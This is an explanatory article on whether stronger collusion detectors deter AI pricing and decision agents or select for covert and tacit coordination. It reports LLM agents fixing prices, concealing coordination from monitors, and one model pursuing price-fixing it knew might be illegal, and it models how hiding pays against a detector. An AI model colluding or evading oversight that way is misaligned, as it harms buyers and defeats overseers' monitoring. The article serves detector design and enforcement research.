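# Do tougher collusion detectors push AI agents toward harder-to-detect coordination?

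## What a collusion detector sees, and how behaviour can change when it gets tougher

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. Agents collude when they should act independently but coordinate in a way that harms a third party, such as a buyer or an overseer. Firms have begun to let agents set prices, and developers let groups of them review code or make decisions together. In each case, someone relies on the agents not to collude.

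A collusion detector is any procedure that flags suspected collusion from agents' messages, actions, prices or internal model states. When a detector improves, agents may change their behaviour. Fewer alarms can then mean that the agents have stopped colluding, or that they are colluding in ways the detector misses.

### Open, covert and tacit collusion

Suppose two shops sell the same drink and each leaves its pricing to an AI agent. Buyers gain because each agent has a reason to undercut the other. The competitive benchmark is the price to expect if each agent maximises its own profit in the current round, without coordination. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) ran LLM pricing agents in a simulated market like this, where each unit costs a seller 1. With two sellers, the competitive benchmark is about 1.47, and the price that maximises their joint profit is about 1.92.

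Under their demand curve, the higher price is also hard to sustain. Each seller earns about 0.22 per potential customer at the competitive price and about 0.34 at the joint price of 1.92. But a seller that cuts its price to 1.60 while its rival stays at 1.92 earns about 0.41 in that round, and the rival's earnings fall to 0.17. Colluding agents therefore need some way to deter each other from undercutting.

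In open collusion, agents make no effort to hide their messages or actions. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which the testing company Andon Labs had three models run competing vending machines for a simulated year and let them email one another under pseudonyms. The models paid $1.50 a bottle, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Anyone with access to the emails could have read the deal.

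Covert collusion has the same purpose, but the agents disguise their messages or actions to evade the detector. One form is steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text.

In tacit collusion, agents coordinate by watching and responding to one another's actions, without any agreement or messages. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told pricing agents in everyday language to maximise long-run profit and let them interact only through prices. Prices settled above the competitive benchmark. The agents tended to respond to a rival's low price by pricing low for several rounds, with fading intensity, which makes undercutting less attractive. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues proved that two pricing strategies can hold prices near the monopoly level even though neither contains an explicit threat and neither seller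 can gain by switching. A detector that looks only for punishment of price cuts would miss such a case.

### Three kinds of evidence

Messages and written reasoning are the most direct evidence of collusion, because an agreement in words shows intent as well as effect, but they are also the easiest evidence for agents to leave out. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) examined one environment in which agents put the coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) simulated committees in which a hidden subset of agents had instructions to steer the vote. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued in public for the favoured option before the vote.

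Two numbers describe how well a detector does in such a test. Recall is the share of collusive cases that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that do. Both are needed because a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best detector Mohsin and Rahman could build to read public positions caught 5% of collusion attempts.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer can read it. Lee and Park compared the written reasoning of nine models, all from 2025 or earlier, with their actual pricing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded the most and wrote plainly about cooperating, so an overseer who read its reasoning could have caught it. The small open model Mistral 7B earned somewhat more than the competitive profit in the two-seller market, but its reasoning contained no cooperative language.

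Actions and prices are harder to withhold, because a seller cannot sell without a price. A screen is a detector that applies a statistical test to market data such as bids or prices. Lee and Park measure collusion on a scale of this kind:

Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (joint-monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means competitive behaviour and 1 means full collusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 with two sellers and 0.36 with three. The benchmark for this score is harder to calculate in a real market. Researchers set costs and demand in a simulation, but an authority has to estimate them, and an error can look like collusion or mask it. Market data may also not show which agent is responsible.

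Agents' messages don't always match their actions. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents a private channel inside a cooperative task, without telling them to collude. The pair gained an advantage over the other agents in 11 of 19 models, but the messages looked clearly more collusive in only 2. Different thresholds exaggerate this contrast. Any gain above zero counted as an advantage, so chance alone would put about half the models in that group, while the message score had to rise by a full point on a five-point scale. Still, the two measures identify different cases, so a detector that reads only messages will miss agents that collude without saying so, and will flag agents that plan to collude but never do.

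The remaining source of evidence is the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. A probe is a small classifier trained on them. Rose and colleagues report probes that separated colluding from honest groups almost perfectly, even in a card game where the colluders signalled through ordinary-looking public messages. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random collusive case scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method for each of four models reached 0.99 or more.

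Mohsin and Rahman then added a control group of agents that were instructed to collude and refused. The published type of probe did not separate these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A new probe, trained on data that included refusers, did separate them, but its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when the instruction was no longer in the text the model processed. Both probes had mostly detected the instruction to collude, and the decision to collude much less. The decision can still be detected to some extent. When agents with identical prompts chose freely whether to join, a probe trained on their choices reached an AUROC of 0.73 and, used as a monitor, caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

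Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, found signs of misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in the internal states of 86% of colluders before they replied. That figure should also be compared with the rate among refusers. Reading activations also requires access to the model itself, which a buyer or a competition authority usually lacks.

### What makes a detector tougher

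"Tougher" can mean three things. A detector can catch more of the kind of collusion it already detects, for instance by flagging 90% of openly colluding groups instead of 50%. It can cover more kinds, as when an overseer who has only read messages starts to screen prices as well. Or the detector can stay the same while an alarm carries a heavier penalty. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists possible penalties for an AI agent: a lower reward, the loss of tools or communication channels, or temporary or permanent exclusion from the market.

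These changes have different effects on the incentive to disguise collusion. The expected penalty is roughly the chance of an alarm times the size of the penalty. If a detector catches 50% of open collusion and 5% of covert collusion, the expected penalty for open collusion is ten times as high. Raising the detection rate for open collusion to 90% makes it eighteen times as high, so disguise becomes relatively more attractive. Doubling the penalty leaves the ratio at ten but doubles the penalty that a successful disguise avoids. Raising the detection rate for covert collusion lowers the ratio.

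### How colluding agents can respond

When a detector gets tougher, a group that was colluding may stop. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a similar change between two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, whereas its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. The rivals had also changed, and Andon Labs does not attribute the difference to a detector, so the cause is unclear.

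A group may also collude less, for example by holding the price at 1.60 instead of 1.92, or by fixing prices in fewer markets. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which simple learning agents paid a penalty for prices above the market average. Collusion fell as the penalty rose, and approached zero only when the penalty was large. Deterrence is a partial or complete fall in collusion that happens because the expected penalty makes collusion not worth attempting.

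Displacement occurs when misconduct moves to another place, time, target or method in response to enforcement. Concealment is displacement to a method chosen because the detector is less likely to notice it, as when openly colluding agents start to disguise their messages. Agents may also stop messaging each other and collude tacitly, which leaves nothing for a detector that reads messages to find. Not every group can do this. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that tacit coordination weakened or vanished when sellers differed in their planning horizons, data or algorithms, and that five agents failed to coordinate where two had succeeded.

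Enforcement can also reduce misconduct beyond the places or methods it targets, an effect that crime researchers call diffusion of benefits. Agents that cannot tell which channels the detector covers might give up covert schemes along with open ones.

Any of these responses can come about by three routes, and the routes place very different demands on the agent.

- **Reasoning.** An agent that knows or suspects that someone is watching can work out what to do about it within a single task. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, and later moved towards similar coordination anyway, including proposals to split up products between sellers.
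- **Training.** A developer can use the detector's verdict as a penalty that changes the model. Each update makes flagged behaviour less likely. If covert collusion earns a profit and draws no penalty, the same updates can strengthen it, and the model needs no notion that a detector exists.
- **Selection by operators.** Here no agent has to change at all. Operators withdraw the systems that raise alarms and keep the rest. Start with 80 openly and 20 covertly colluding groups and remove 90% of the first kind and 5% of the second: 8 open and 19 covert groups remain. Collusion has fallen by almost three quarters, and the covert share of what is left has risen from 20% to 70%. What happens next depends on which survivors the operators copy.

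Copying whatever earns the most can itself favour coordination. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, over three rounds of automatic rewriting, pricing instructions increasingly included ways for sellers to move prices in parallel. Operators can also weaken a penalty. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could slightly modify a sanctioned agent and redeploy it with a clean record.

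### Why counting alarms does not settle the matter

An operator who installs a better detector will naturally count the alarms it raises. In an example with 1,000 groups of agents, 80 collude openly, 20 collude covertly and 900 are honest. Leaving false alarms aside for now, the old detector catches 50% of open cases and 5% of covert ones, which gives 40 + 1 = 41 alarms. The new one catches 90% of open cases and still 5% of covert ones. The table shows what the operator would see under different responses by the agents.

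| Detector and response | Open groups | Covert groups | Alarms | Groups still colluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 80 | 20 | 41 | 100 |
| New detector, nobody reacts | 80 | 20 | 73 | 100 |
| New detector, 60 open groups stop | 20 | 20 | 19 | 40 |
| New detector, 60 open groups turn covert | 20 | 80 | 22 | 100 |
| New detector, 9 open groups stop and 54 turn covert | 17 | 74 | 19 | 91 |

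Alarms fall from 41 to 19 if 60 open groups stop colluding, which cuts collusion by more than half. If the same 60 groups turn covert instead, alarms fall to 22 but collusion doesn't fall at all. The last row also shows 19 alarms, yet 91 groups are still colluding. The operator sees only the number of alarms, which depends on two unknowns, how many groups collude openly and how many collude covertly.

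False alarms make the two cases even harder to tell apart. If the new detector wrongly flags 1% of honest groups, the expected totals become about 29 if the 60 groups stop colluding and 31 if they turn covert. Chance alone would typically move either total by three or four. More precise estimates of the two catch rates would not help much, because the example already assumes that the operator knows them exactly. The operator needs a measure of collusion that does not depend on the detector, such as how much buyers are overcharged. This measure would also reflect any reduction in harm if disguised schemes work less well than open ones.

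There are three views on which of these outcomes to expect. The first is that tougher detection mainly deters collusion, because disguise cuts into profits and is unreliable, and many colluders will give up once the easy method is no longer profitable. The second is that it mainly favours concealment, because colluders the detector misses keep their profits and avoid the penalty. The third is that the result depends on how the detector is built, especially on whether it covers the methods colluders would turn to next. Which view is right depends on how many colluding agents have a workable disguise available, how much it cuts into their profits, and whether a detector that gets better at catching open collusion also gets better at catching covert collusion. It also depends on whether agents adapt by reasoning, through training, or because operators keep the systems that were never caught.

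## The view that tougher detection mostly deters

Hiding collusion is harder than colluding in the open. Agents that disguise their messages need a shared disguise, they misread each other more often, and the detector may still catch them. On the deterrence view, these difficulties lead most colluders to go back to competing, rather than hide their collusion, when a better detector makes open collusion unprofitable.

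Economists usually start from Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, in which people offend when the expected gain outweighs the expected punishment. Andresen (2010) argues in *Displacement* that offenders who change their plans because the risk has risen must be weighing risks against rewards, so a high enough risk should deter them. Criminologists have looked for this effect for decades, mostly by measuring how crime changes around the places where police crack down.

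### A choice between competing, open collusion and covert collusion

Suppose an agent picks whichever of three options has the highest expected payoff. Competing is the baseline and pays 0. Open collusion brings a gain G, but with probability p the detector catches it and the agent pays a penalty F. Covert collusion brings only a fraction e of the gain, because disguised coordination works less well. It also costs c to hide, and the detector catches it with probability q. If agents keep their gains even when the detector catches them, the payoffs are:

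- Competing: 0
- Open collusion: G − pF
- Covert collusion: eG − c − qF

The table uses G = 100, F = 200, e = 0.6 and c = 15.

| Chance of catching open collusion (p) | Chance of catching covert collusion (q) | Open collusion pays | Covert collusion pays | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 60 | 35 | Open collusion |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | −20 | 35 | Covert collusion |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | −20 | −5 | Competing |

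When the detector catches 20% of open schemes, the agent has no reason to hide its collusion. When it catches 60% of open schemes but still only 5% of covert ones, the agent switches to covert collusion. The agent competes only once the detector also catches 25% of covert schemes.

Covert collusion beats open collusion when

(p − q)F > (1 − e)G + c

The left side is the expected penalty that the agent avoids by disguising its collusion. The right side is the gain it gives up plus the effort of the disguise, which is 40 + 15 = 55 in this example. With q at 0.05, the agent switches to covert collusion once p passes 0.325, well before open collusion becomes unprofitable at p = 0.5. Covert collusion stays profitable until q reaches 0.225.

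A lot therefore depends on whether the detector improves against both open and covert collusion. Before penalties, covert collusion earns 60 − 15 = 45, which is 45% of what open collusion earns. If its expected penalty is also at least 45% of the penalty for open collusion, covert collusion becomes unprofitable no later than open collusion does, and the agent never gains by hiding, however tough the detector becomes. In the first row of the table, the expected penalty for covert collusion is only 25% of the penalty for open collusion. Tripling both detection chances, to 0.6 and 0.15, would still leave covert collusion with a profit of 15.

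Heavier penalties have the same problem. At the original detection chances of 0.2 and 0.05, doubling the penalty to 400 cuts the payoff from open collusion to 20 and from covert collusion to 25, so the agent colludes covertly. The penalty has to exceed 900 to deter covert collusion as well.

Even so, a switch to covert collusion reduces the harm. The gain falls from 100 to 60, and if buyers lose roughly what the agents gain, their loss falls by 40%. Some agents will also be worse at hiding than others. Suppose ten agents collude openly, and five of them could disguise their collusion well (e = 0.6) and five badly (e = 0.2). When p rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and q stays at 0.05, the five that can hide well switch to covert collusion. The other five stop, because covert collusion would leave them with 20 − 15 − 10 = −5. The total gain falls from 1,000 to 300, although half of the agents are still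 colluding. Supporters of the deterrence view expect that in most cases many colluders will give up and the rest will do less damage.

### What happened around crime hot spots

In hot spots policing, officers concentrate on small places with a lot of crime, such as a street corner or a single block. If offenders moved elsewhere in response, crime would rise in nearby streets.

Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 65 studies for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews. In 27 of the studies, researchers assigned the extra policing at random, and in the other 38 they compared treated and untreated places without random assignment. Of the 78 tests in these studies, 62 showed noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. On average, crime in treated places was 0.132 standard deviations lower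 than in comparison places, which is a small effect. In the randomised trials alone, the difference was 0.109 standard deviations.

Forty of the tests also measured crime in the surrounding area. The results leaned towards diffusion of benefits in 29 and towards displacement in 11. The pooled effect was a small but statistically significant diffusion of 0.086. Displacement was statistically significant in only one test, a foot-patrol trial in Philadelphia that compared 60 patrolled hot spots with 60 others. The patrolled areas still did 23% better than the controls, and *A location discrete choice model of crime* reports 53 violent crimes prevented, net of those displaced.

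Other reviews of policing agree that displacement is not the usual result, though they give less support to diffusion. In *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) found 44 eligible studies and pooled the results of the 16 that had enough data. Crime fell significantly in the targeted areas and did not change significantly in the areas around them, though the results leaned towards diffusion. In *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, Telep and colleagues (2014) looked at programmes covering areas larger than hot spots, in case crime had moved further than a block or two. They identified 43 studies and pooled 20. Crime again fell in the targeted areas, and they found no significant displacement or diffusion overall. The reviews draw partly on the same studies, so their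 agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, give two reasons why crime would fall where police have not increased their efforts. Offenders don't know how far the extra risk extends, and they exaggerate how much less rewarding the crime has become for the effort. Both fit the choice model, because an agent acts on what it believes the chance of detection to be. An agent that believes q is 0.25 will compete even if the true figure is 0.05.

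*Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (Carvalho and Guerra, 2025) suggests that police can create this kind of uncertainty on purpose. Carvalho and Guerra analysed 3,423 surprise roadblocks, called blitzes, in the Brazilian city of Fortaleza in 2012 and 2013. In each blitz, officers searched around 100 vehicles over five or six hours. The police chose the sites for road safety rather than in response to recent rises in crime, which makes cause and effect easier to separate. An average blitz cut violent crime in the area by 35%. Crime rose by 6% just after the police left, but a drop over the next two to three days cancelled that out, and no crime appeared to move to blocks within 1.5 km. Carvalho and Guerra think the unpredictable timing and location may have kept displacement low. They also describe a hot spots programme in Dallas, where violent crime at the targeted places fell by 11% in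 the first year without signs of spatial displacement.

### Trials in which crime moved

A much larger trial in Bogotá gave a less encouraging result. In 2016 the city selected 1,919 streets with moderate to high crime. It raised daily patrol time from about 92 minutes to 169 on a random 756 of them for eight months. Some streets also got better lighting and clean-up. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, found modest effects on the treated streets and signs that crime had moved nearby. They could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2%.

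In the 2019 version of the paper, Blattman and colleagues added up direct effects and spillovers and estimated that property crimes rose by 990 while violent crimes fell by 177. The overall increase of about 800 crimes, or 2%, could have been chance, but the difference between property and violent crime was statistically significant. They suggest that crimes of passion may never happen if police are present at the right moment, whereas a thief still wants the money and can go elsewhere.

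This matters for collusion because it is a calculated offence. Blattman and colleagues also cite research from Mexico in which drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased, and an experiment in India in which drunk drivers took other routes to avoid police checkpoints. Still, Braga and colleagues report 17% fewer night-time accidents and 25% fewer night-time deaths for the Indian crackdown.

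The Bogotá result is also less firm than it looks. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) describes the displacement of property crime as only marginally significant and warns that the usual tests can mislead when almost every street is close to a treated one. Braga and colleagues object that the trial's crime categories mixed some violent and property offences, which blurs the contrast that the passion-versus-calculation explanation depends on. In their own review, hot spots policing had its largest average effect on drug offences (0.244), which are often committed for money.

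Still, the trial exposes a weakness in the older evidence. Blattman and colleagues note that the median hot spots study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and that some studies looked for displaced crime only one or two blocks away. Such studies would have missed a small rise in crime on each of several thousand streets. In *Hot spots policing in a high-crime environment*, Collazos, García and colleagues (2021) report a second large Colombian trial, which randomly assigned extra patrols to 384 of 967 hot spots in Medellín for six months. It did not settle whether extra patrols displace crime. According to Blattman and colleagues, the direct effects were small, there was no evidence that benefits spread, and the margin of error was too wide to rule out displacement.

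### Moving to another street and changing the method

Most of this research concerns spatial displacement, in which crime moves to another place. An agent that starts disguising its messages stays in the same market but changes its method, which criminologists call tactical displacement. Evidence that crime rarely moves to nearby places therefore doesn't show that offenders rarely switch to methods that are harder to detect.

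Police data are also poorly suited to detecting concealment. Hot spots studies rely mainly on crime reports, emergency calls and arrests, which all depend on someone noticing the offence. In the early 1990s, New York police sent special narcotics teams into several neighbourhoods with heavy drug dealing. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12*, part of a manual for police analysts, dealers moved their sales from the kerb into the foyers of apartment buildings. Passers-by can't report a sale they don't see, so calls could fall even if dealers sold as much as before. Records from tax, fishing and customs enforcement can show a change of method more directly.

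Guerette and Bowers (2009) tried to cover every type of displacement in their review of 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular offences harder or riskier through measures such as locks, cameras and lighting. They found signs of displacement in 26% of the examinations and of diffusion in 27%. The breakdown in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* is less reassuring than these totals, which supporters of the deterrence view often cite.

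| What might change | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

Place is the only row where diffusion is more common than displacement. In the other four rows combined, researchers found displacement in 84 of 300 examinations (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). For changes of method, the counts are 11 and 6, too few to support much of a conclusion either way. The figures don't measure how much crime moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and describes the results as a general guide.

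A later review by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, covers studies published up to March 2021 and shows that little has changed. Of 69 studies that tried to measure displacement, 38 found some, and 28 of those found spatial displacement. Only three studies found changes of method, two of them about burglary and one about piracy. Only 33 studies tried to measure diffusion, and 30 of them found it. If researchers were more likely to report on diffusion when they had seen signs of it, that share overstates how often it occurs.

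The best evidence on what offenders did comes from Jersey City, where police cracked down on one area of street prostitution and one of drug dealing. Researchers watched the streets and interviewed arrested offenders. Braga and colleagues report falls of 45% at the prostitution site and 58% at the drug site, with benefits spreading to the surrounding blocks. NIJ, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, reports that offenders resisted moving because they preferred familiar surroundings, but might change their methods to avoid getting caught. Andresen also notes that the researchers found tactical displacement, meaning a change in methods. In this one study, then, offenders gave up some crime, did not move, and changed how they committed some of the rest.

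Even complete displacement can be hard to detect. Andresen imagines nine neighbourhoods in a three-by-three grid, with ten crimes per period in the middle one and five in each of the others. Police halve crime in the middle, but the other five crimes move to the outer neighbourhoods. The outer total rises from 40 to 45, but if crimes occur independently, a total of 40 typically varies by about six anyway. An evaluator would record a clear success in the middle and no significant change outside it. Andresen concludes that measured displacement is probably too low.

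### The criminologists' reply

Criminologists who favour the deterrence view accept that some displacement goes unseen, but they reply that offenders can't adapt as freely as the objection assumes. Hesseling (1994), in *Displacement*, writes that offenders are most likely to switch to crimes that are familiar or that resemble the one they gave up. They know certain places and have certain skills, and learning new ones takes time, so c in the model is high for anything unfamiliar. *Step 12* concludes from this that police can work out the easiest change for offenders to make, and then block it or watch for it.

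New methods may also work badly. After British post offices installed barriers against robbery, some robbers tried sledgehammers, with little success. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49* uses the barriers as an example of a "broad-spectrum" measure, which protects against many variations of a crime as well as the usual one. A similarly broad detector would raise q as well as p.

Displacement is often small where researchers can count the substitute crimes. In 1980 Germany began to enforce a law requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets, which made a thief without one easy to spot. Motorcycle thefts fell from about 150,000 a year to about 50,000 by 1986. Car thefts rose from about 64,000 to 70,000, and bicycle thefts rose for a while but ended below their 1980 level. Even if every additional car theft replaced a motorcycle theft, the switch to cars would account for only about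 6% of the fall.

The same guide describes an opposite case, in which thieves switched targets. From 1970, new cars sold in Britain had to have steering locks. New cars fell from 20.9% of all stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but the overall theft rate stayed about the same because thieves took older cars without locks. An old car suited them nearly as well as a new one and was no harder to steal, so e was close to 1 and c close to 0. Over a longer period, the locks did seem to reduce thefts for temporary use.

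Complete displacement seems to be rare. Hesseling reviewed 55 studies and found no evidence of displacement in 22. In the other 33, only some of the crime appeared to move. CREST adds that displacement doesn't mean a measure has failed, since the displaced crimes may be fewer or less serious than those it prevented.

This reply works well against the claim that enforcement only moves crime around, but less well against the claim that it leads people to conceal crime, because comparing crimes prevented with crimes displaced requires counting both. German police could count stolen cars because owners report them, but buyers can't report a price-fixing agreement they don't know about. Braga and colleagues quote the criminologists Barr and Pease, who thought that if displacement were complete, "no research study, however massive, is likely to resolve the issue". The same difficulty limits the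 critics, who can't treat a lack of evidence as a sign that hidden crime must exist.

### How far AI agents resemble street offenders

Colluding agents have to change methods together, which is harder than a burglar changing methods alone, because each agent must understand the other's disguised signals. If a partner misses half of those signals and the gain halves as a result, e falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the covert payoff at q = 0.05 falls from 35 to 5. A switch from open to tacit collusion may often fail in mixed groups, given the trouble dissimilar sellers had in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, though copies of the same model would probably have less trouble. Each partner could also become a witness against the others, a weakness that leniency programmes exploit in human cartels.

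Agents may be as uncertain as street offenders about where they are likely to be caught. An agent usually cannot see which channels an operator reads, or how often. Unannounced checks could therefore deter collusion well beyond the channels they cover, much as the blitzes did in Fortaleza. This would happen only if the agent considers that it might be checked, or if its training included enough checks to change its behaviour.

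AI agents' motives give less reason to expect deterrence. An agent instructed to maximise profit has the same reason to collude in every round. *The Evidence on Displacement* lists offenders who want money among those more likely to look for another target, and career criminals among those more willing to learn new skills. For such agents, the increase in property crime in Bogotá may be a better guide than the average hot spots study.

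Lack of familiarity is also a much weaker barrier for a language model. People stick to the streets they know and need time to learn a new technique, but a model may have read about pricing, codes and signalling before it enters a market, and a developer can copy whatever one agent has learned to thousands of others. If hiding costs nothing (c = 0), the covert payoff in the table's second row rises from 35 to 50, and the detector has to catch 30% of covert schemes instead of 22.5% to make them unprofitable.

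Removing offenders may achieve little if others take their place, a pattern criminologists call perpetrator displacement. CREST reports that after the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking by bypassing checks or passing on information and access cards. If an operator shuts down a colluding agent and starts another from the same model, the new agent is nearly identical to the old one.

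The largest difference between people and AI agents may be the penalty itself. People dislike fines and prison without any training, so F is above zero for them. An AI agent weighs a penalty only if its objective or its training gives it a reason to. If it is indifferent to losing its tools or its place in the market, F is zero, so open collusion yields 100 at any value of p and the agent has no reason to stop or hide. A better detector can still reduce collusion in that case, but only if someone acts on the alarms by blocking the deal, removing the agent or retraining the model.

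## The view that tougher detection mostly selects for concealment

The concealment view holds that many colluders facing a better detector or a heavier fine will lose less by becoming harder to catch than by stopping. Even if no agent weighs the two options, enforcement removes the colluders that are easy to detect and leaves the rest.

### Why heavier penalties encourage hiding

Economists call offenders' efforts to escape detection "avoidance." In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico (2006) argues that avoidance is half of the enforcement problem in practice, but that enforcement theory largely ignores it and gives the state's detection efforts a decisive role.

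In the simplest version of Becker's model, an offender's chance of getting caught depends only on the police. A government could then save money by hiring few officers and setting very high fines. In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, Malik (1990) assumed instead that offenders can pay to lower their chance of getting caught. A higher fine gives them a reason to spend more on avoidance, and that spending is a cost to society, so the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one.

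The choice model in the previous section gave hiding a fixed cost and a fixed result. Suppose instead that a colluder decides how much to spend on hiding. If it spends nothing, the detector catches it half the time. If it spends h, the chance falls to 0.5 / (1 + h/10). With a penalty F, it picks the h that makes this total as small as possible:

0.5F / (1 + h/10) + h

The first term is the expected penalty and the second is the cost of hiding.

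| Penalty (F) | Spending on hiding (h) | Chance of getting caught | Expected penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 80 | 10 | 25% | 20 | 30 |
| 320 | 30 | 12.5% | 40 | 70 |

When the penalty rises from 80 to 320, the colluder triples its spending on hiding and halves its chance of getting caught, so its expected penalty only doubles. Its total cost rises from 30 to 70, which is still enough to stop an agent that gains 50 from collusion, but an agent that gains 100 will carry on and hide it better. A better detector has the same effect here as a heavier penalty, provided that hiding still cuts the chance of detection by the same proportion.

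Punishing the concealment as well is an obvious remedy, but some kinds of avoidance are hard to punish. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* gives the example of people who never create incriminating evidence, and finds that deterring some kinds of avoidance does not necessarily reduce avoidance overall. An operator could ban coded messages between pricing agents, but it could hardly penalise tacitly colluding agents for not messaging each other.

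Penalties can also show offenders what to change. *Good Faith and Law Evasion* argues that laws can defeat themselves by giving people a reason to change their conduct and guidance on how to do it. If the new conduct is harmless, the law has worked, but sometimes the new conduct is as harmful as the old and merely falls outside the rule.

### Selection without intent

Selection by operators can favour concealment without any of this reasoning, and repeated rounds strengthen the effect. Suppose 90% of an operator's systems are honest at the start, 8% collude openly and 2% collude covertly. Each round, the operator removes 50% of the open colluders, 5% of the covert ones and, because of false alarms, 1% of the honest systems. No system changes its behaviour. The table starts with 100 systems, so later rows contain fractions.

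| Round | Honest | Open | Covert | Covert, as share of colluders | Covert, as share of all systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 89.1 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 32% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 87.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 63% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 85.6 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 86% | 1.8% |

After five rounds, the share of systems that collude has fallen from 10% to about 2%, and the share that collude covertly has also fallen slightly. But 86% of the remaining colluders are covert, so an investigator who examined only known cases of collusion might conclude that agents had learned to hide.

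Now suppose that collusion is profitable and operators copy whatever earns money, so that a colluding system is 10% likelier than an honest one to be copied each round. After five rounds, covert colluders make up 2.8% of all systems instead of 1.8%. A copying advantage above about 4% more than offsets their higher removal rate, so they gain on honest systems. At 10%, they would make up a tenth of all systems after about thirty rounds, the same share that open and covert colluders together had at the start.

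People who hold the concealment view often conflate two claims. The first is that the collusion that remains is stealthier, which follows whenever a detector removes open colluders faster than covert ones. The second is that there is more covert collusion than before, which requires a further cause, such as a copying advantage for covert colluders or open colluders switching to covert methods.

Even in the second example, the detector did not cause the increase. With the same copying advantage and no detector, covert colluders would have reached 3.0% of systems and all colluders together 15%. How harshly the operator treats open collusion doesn't matter much either. If the operator removed 90% of open colluders each round instead of 50%, nearly all remaining colluders would be covert after five rounds, but without a copying advantage they would still make up only 1.8% of systems.

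Selection alone can make covert collusion more common if open collusion was initially widespread and the surviving systems replace those removed. If 70% of systems start out honest, 28% collude openly and 2% collude covertly, the covert share of all systems rises to only 2.2% after five rounds. A large increase would have to come mostly from colluders changing their methods, or from training, where a similar filter can act on a single model's behaviour.

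### When enforcement covers only one method

Records from customs, tax and fisheries enforcement show offenders making that kind of change. In *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, Yang (2008) accepts that most earlier studies found little displacement, but argues that it can be large when enforcement covers only one of several available methods.

Yang tested this in the Philippines. Importers there often understated the value of their goods to save on duty, so around 1990 private inspectors checked imports from nine countries, including Japan and Hong Kong, before the goods left port. Shipments declared at less than $5,000 were exempt, so importers split up large shipments or undervalued them to get below the limit. The government cut the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 in November. Imports from other countries needed no such inspection, so Yang used them as a comparison group.

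Importers reacted quickly. Shipments worth between $500 and $2,500 rose sharply after the first cut and fell just as sharply after the second. Over the whole change, the share of imports arriving in shipments of $500 to $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to the comparison countries, while the share going to export processing zones rose by 2.7 points. Manufacturers in these zones could import materials without duty or inspection, and local informants told Yang that some of the goods ended up on the domestic market.

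Yang estimates that the government collected $21.9 million more in duty on small shipments but lost $33.3 million through the zones. Including the cost of the extra inspections, it was $36.8 million worse off. Yang also estimates that total use of all the methods he could measure rose by 1.0 point, but the standard error is 1.3, so it may have stayed the same or fallen slightly. Some manufacturers may also have moved into the zones legally, which would have reduced revenue without any smuggling.

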